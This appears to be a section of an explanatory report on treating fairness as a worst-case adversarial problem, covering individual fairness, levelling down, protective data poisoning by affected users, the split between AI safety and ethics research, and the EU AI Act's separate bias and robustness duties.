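| The training data | Everyone as one group | None | The real data with up to a share α of records changed | Poisoning defence |
| Nothing | Everyone as one group | None | The real data only | Ordinary training |

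The formula also covers some alignment tests. For a chatbot, g could be the speakers of one language, δ a rewording of a harmful request, and the loss 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a refusal. The same test then covers both differences in refusal rates between languages and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

A developer who considers the opponent's choices together may prefer a different model than one who considers them separately. In this invented example, group B makes up 10 per cent of users.

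| | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Under attack, group A | Under attack, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 11% | 18% | 19% |

Model 1 has a lower error rate than model 2 for the worst group on unaltered inputs (10 per cent against 11) and a lower average error rate under attack (11.1 per cent against 18.1). But an attacker who can both choose the group and alter the input succeeds 30 per cent of the time against model 1 and only 19 per cent against model 2. A team that tested fairness and robustness separately would therefore pick model 1, even though it is more vulnerable to this attacker.

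### Similar people and similar inputs

Individual fairness is the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, whatever groups they belong to. For a model f that gives each person a score, a common way to write it is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′

where d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, and L limits how fast the score may change.

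If x′ is a slightly altered version of x, the same condition guarantees robustness. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, an applicant scores 0.62, and L is 0.4. Only records more than 0.12/0.4 = 0.3 away from the applicant's can score below 0.5. The lender must therefore approve everyone closer than that, and an attacker who can only change the applicant's record by less than 0.3 can't cause a refusal.

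Robustness and individual fairness need different measures of distance. In robustness research, distance usually represents how much an attacker can change an input, often without anyone noticing, while in individual fairness it represents the differences between people that ought to matter. Two equally qualified applicants may have very different-looking CVs, so a distance based on the text would put them far apart and allow the model to score them differently. Most of the moral judgement is in deciding that the two applicants are alike, which somebody has to do.

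Individual fairness also doesn't require correct answers. A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies the condition, but the worst-case formula would penalise it for its errors. The condition works for scores but not for yes-or-no decisions, because any cut-off separates some people who are almost identical.

Counterfactual fairness, a related idea, requires a prediction to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. Other facts about the person might also have been different in that case, so the change can be large. In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) measure how close a classifier comes to meeting a version of this requirement by the probability that its prediction stays the same after the change. This measure has the same form as a robustness score. But working out what someone's record would have looked like in another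 group requires a causal model, which they note people rarely have, so they had to estimate it from majority-group members with similar records.

### When the worst group gains and the gap grows

Parity depends on how groups compare with each other, while the worst-case formula depends only on the loss of the group that does worst. One model can therefore beat another on one measure and lose to it on the other, as in this invented example.

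| | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20% | 25% | 25% | 5 points |
| New model | 8% | 18% | 18% | 10 points |
| Levelled-down model | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The new model is better for both groups and ranks higher under the formula, but it doubles the gap between them. Whether the wider gap matters depends on how the model is used. If a medical model misses fewer illnesses in both groups, few patients would prefer the old one. But if the two groups compete for the same jobs, members of group B may get fewer of them because the model now recognises the other group's qualifications so much better.

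A developer could rewrite the formula so that the opponent picks two groups and the loss is the difference between their error rates. The levelled-down model then scores best, even though it is worst for everyone. A compromise is to minimise the worst group's error plus λ times the gap, which selects the new model when λ is below 1.2 and the levelled-down one when λ is above it. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give a point of inequality, because the adversarial framing doesn't determine λ.

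Researchers can report the measures separately instead of combining them. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) measures quality of service by worst-group accuracy, equality of errors by the gap in true positive rates, and equality of results by the ratio of favourable outcomes. The formula deals directly only with quality of service.

### Harms without an attacker

The opponent in the formula can be imaginary. Worst-group training, for instance, is useful even if nobody is attacking the model, though the reason for minimising the maximum is then different.

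An attacker will concentrate on the weakest group, whereas the number of accidental errors depends on how many people are in each group. Suppose a repair lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points in a group of 50 people and raises it by 1 point in a group of 10,000. The repair would prevent 5 errors and cause 100. It may still be right if the people a system serves worst should come first, but that priority is an ethical claim that doesn't follow from security reasoning.

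The formula also leaves open which groups belong in G and which harms count as losses. A group left out of G doesn't affect the result, however badly the system treats it. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, give the example of navigation apps that send drivers through small towns to avoid busy highways. These apps may treat all their users equally while filling the streets of residents who don't use them with traffic. They also point out that a face recognition system for surveillance could work equally well for every skin colour and still take away everybody's privacy.

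Kulynych and colleagues model the problem as a well-meaning company that maximises both its own profit and its estimate of the benefit to society. For one class of benefit functions, they show that a small error in the estimate causes a loss to society that grows roughly with the square of the error. Small errors may therefore do little damage, but leaving out a whole town is a large error, and a worst-case calculation over the company's own users wouldn't reveal it.

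### People who attack a system to protect themselves

Security researchers usually treat the attacker as the wrongdoer, but Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that the people a system watches or judges may have good reasons to attack it. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

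Albert and colleagues give examples of useful attacks. Membership inference could show that a company used someone's photograph without permission, which might help that person sue. Altering pictures of a protest could stop software from identifying the people in them. Extracting information from a lender's hidden model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or sex. They also warn of an arms race in which a state responds to each disguise with more intrusive surveillance, ending with iris scans or gait recognition.

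Kulynych and colleagues call tools for this kind of self-defence protective optimization technologies. In one simulation, they used German credit data to model a bank that wrongly refused loans to people with little money in their accounts. Volunteers took out and repaid carefully chosen loans so that the bank's next model would learn from them. Ten such loans, equal to 1.25 per cent of the training data, cut wrongful refusals in the target group by 9. They also led the bank to approve more people who would not repay, which would harm the bank and possibly borrowers who fall into debt.

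Another of their simulations shows harm moving to third parties. In Leonia, New Jersey, drivers started cutting through town when traffic on the highway slowed to about 31 miles an hour. By making selected streets up to 75 per cent slower, the town could keep them out until highway speeds fell to about 19 miles an hour. The diverted cars would probably go through other towns.

Ben-Dov and colleagues studied a minority whose members change the labels on their own data to reduce unfairness, the reverse of fairness poisoning. In one example, changing 66 labels reduced a measure of the gap in error rates by more than 75 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain number of changes, the gap began to grow again. A company that screened its data for unusual combinations of group and label might well mistake these records for an attack and remove them.

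Some protective methods work on a finished model. In experiments by Bhange and colleagues, users of a simulated platform pooled what they learned from its outputs and slightly altered their own pictures so that the platform would classify them correctly. On the ten classes that the platform recognised worst in a standard set of 100, the method reached about 83 per cent accuracy with 22,000 queries. Users acting alone could reach 98 per cent, but 1,000 of them needed 2.3 million queries in total. The technique is an ordinary evasion attack except that the users want the correct classification, and the platform cannot directly check their intentions.

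This conflicts with robustness. The guarantee from randomized smoothing, for example, applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. If the model misclassifies someone, no change to their input smaller than the guaranteed distance can correct the result. Making a model more robust before making it accurate for a badly served group can therefore take away the group's means of correcting the model's errors.

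*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024) reports that, in tests that included worst-group training, a coordinated group's success in influencing a model also depended heavily on the training algorithm. An owner who changes the algorithm to help a small group should therefore check how much power the change gives to organised members of that group, or to attackers posing as them.

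*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examines the social impact statements in 88 papers about attacks and defences at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, for signs of how security-minded researchers see these questions. In 62 of the statements, researchers treated robustness as good in itself, regardless of what the system was for. They portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good in 38, and rejected this view in only 8. The conference required the statements, and 58 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they may reflect habit more than settled beliefs.

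### Naming the owner as the adversary

A defender of the shared framing can reply that a threat model may name anyone as the adversary, including the system's owner. Fairness auditors already do this when they prepare for an owner who falsifies answers. The auditor's problem has the same shape as the developer's:

min over audits, max over the owner's manipulations, of the unfairness that remains hidden

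The bank simulation also fits the adversarial framing. The volunteers choose their loans by anticipating how the bank will retrain its model for profit, just as a poisoner anticipates how an ordinary developer will train a model. The mathematics is the same whether the people changing the data are fraudsters or wrongly refused borrowers.

This is a good answer to the objection that adversarial methods always favour whoever owns the system, but it doesn't settle what to do when two reasonable threat models conflict. A police force may want its face recognition to identify people in disguise because robbers wear disguises, while protesters who wear the same disguises need it to fail. No loss function can satisfy both groups. People have to decide whether the police should have the system at all, or under what legal limits.

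A company normally pays for its own security tests, and it has little reason to commission one that treats it as the adversary. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, doubt that service providers always have the incentive or the means to reduce the harm their systems cause. A regulator, an independent auditor or the affected people therefore need to support work that uses threat models naming the owner as the adversary. Albert and colleagues suggested in 2020 that vendors should refuse to help clients strengthen systems against attack where human rights are at risk. They conceded that it had been difficult to restrain the spyware industry with voluntary rules of this sort.

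An honest owner with a conventional threat model can still overlook the people a defence harms. Richards and Matuszek, whose speech defence rejected some honest users more often than others, argue that the strength of a defence should depend on where a robot works. A home companion robot poses less danger than an industrial machine, so it may not justify as many wrongful rejections. The worst-case formula can account for these rejections only if the loss includes them as a harm.

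### How divided the research fields are

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and examined who wrote with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one camp. The share was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the total but lowers each camp's figure.

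These shares imply that about 51 per cent of collaborations would have been within one field if researchers had paired up regardless of field. The divide is still large, but the 83.1 per cent figure may exaggerate it. The three figures are consistent if the count covered only pairs of authors labelled safety or ethics, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had a mixed label. The count may therefore have left out many people who work in both fields.

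The claim that a few people hold safety and ethics research together is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would appear in the same network without any divide between the fields.

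*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the content of 3,555 papers. It classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged, meaning that they neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined the two fields' concerns. Only 59 papers did both. A language model assigned the scores, and the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, with substantial agreement after seeing the model's explanations. A narrow technical paper may have no reason to discuss another field, so disengagement need not mean hostility.

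None of the 59 bridging papers addressed adversarial robustness, while about 20 per cent of the disengaged papers did. This suggests that robustness is not currently a topic that connects the two communities. However, the ethics papers came from two specialist conferences and the safety papers mainly from an earlier collection, selected laboratories and individual researchers. The sample could therefore easily miss work on both fairness and robustness published elsewhere, such as the studies of fairness constraints and adversarial training by Tran and colleagues and by Chai and Wang.

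Fairness and alignment researchers engage with each other more often over values. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, as did a similar share of the papers that criticised the other field's approach, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. The most active exchange is therefore about whose values a system should follow, which the worst-case formula takes as given. A shared formula could help researchers who already agree on which groups to protect and from which harms, but it is unlikely to settle disagreements about those choices.

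### Methods the fields share and methods the framing omits

Both fields use red teaming, audits and tools for explaining a model's behaviour, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that they use them differently. Ethics researchers often audit for bias and want explanations that affected people can act on. Safety researchers more often assess the risk of misuse or loss of control, and study a model's internal workings to monitor it.

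These methods suit the worst-case framing because they look for failures that an average score hides. The methods can also support each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest that bias audits use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internals. They also suggest building benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaks and stay within limits on unfairness at the same time. Such benchmarks would also need to count wrongful refusals.

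Participatory methods, in which affected people help design and judge a system, can reveal groups and harms that the developer didn't list, which a minimise-the-maximum formula doesn't do. For example, the residents of a town full of diverted traffic could have identified the harm to them at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no participatory methods in the safety papers.

Redress concerns what happens after an error. Suppose two agencies each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of honest claimants. One has no appeals, while the other reverses four-fifths of its wrongful refusals within a week, leaving 1 per cent of honest claimants without their money. A formula based only on the model's first decision gives both agencies the same score. The developer could add a penalty for uncorrected errors to the loss, but this wouldn't give claimants a right to appeal or a person to hear them.

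Minimising the maximum harm can also lead the owner to overlook the option of not deploying a system, because this method selects the best available option even if it is unacceptable. For example, it would select the safest of ten models even if that model would wrongly accuse 8 per cent of honest claimants in the worst group. The owner can guard against this by including the existing process, or no system at all, among the options and by setting a limit on harm in advance. Someone other than the owner may need to set that limit, especially if the owner profits from deployment.

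### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers bias and security in separate articles. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 10 requires providers to look for and take steps against biases in their data that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

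A provider who treated these as separate checklists could miss an attack on fairness. The data team might find no serious bias in the original records, and the security team might confirm that overall accuracy stayed high in a poisoning test, but neither would have measured whether the poisoned model made far more errors for one group. Article 9 of the Act gives providers a reason to connect the two, because it requires them to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 15 also mentions bias, in systems that keep learning from their own outputs.

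The Act's cybersecurity duty covers "unauthorised third parties", so it treats outsiders, rather than the provider, as the adversary. People who altered their own inputs to correct a system's errors could be treated as attackers. Other parts of the law, such as the duties on bias, documentation and human oversight, have to protect the public from the provider.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Providers can check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.
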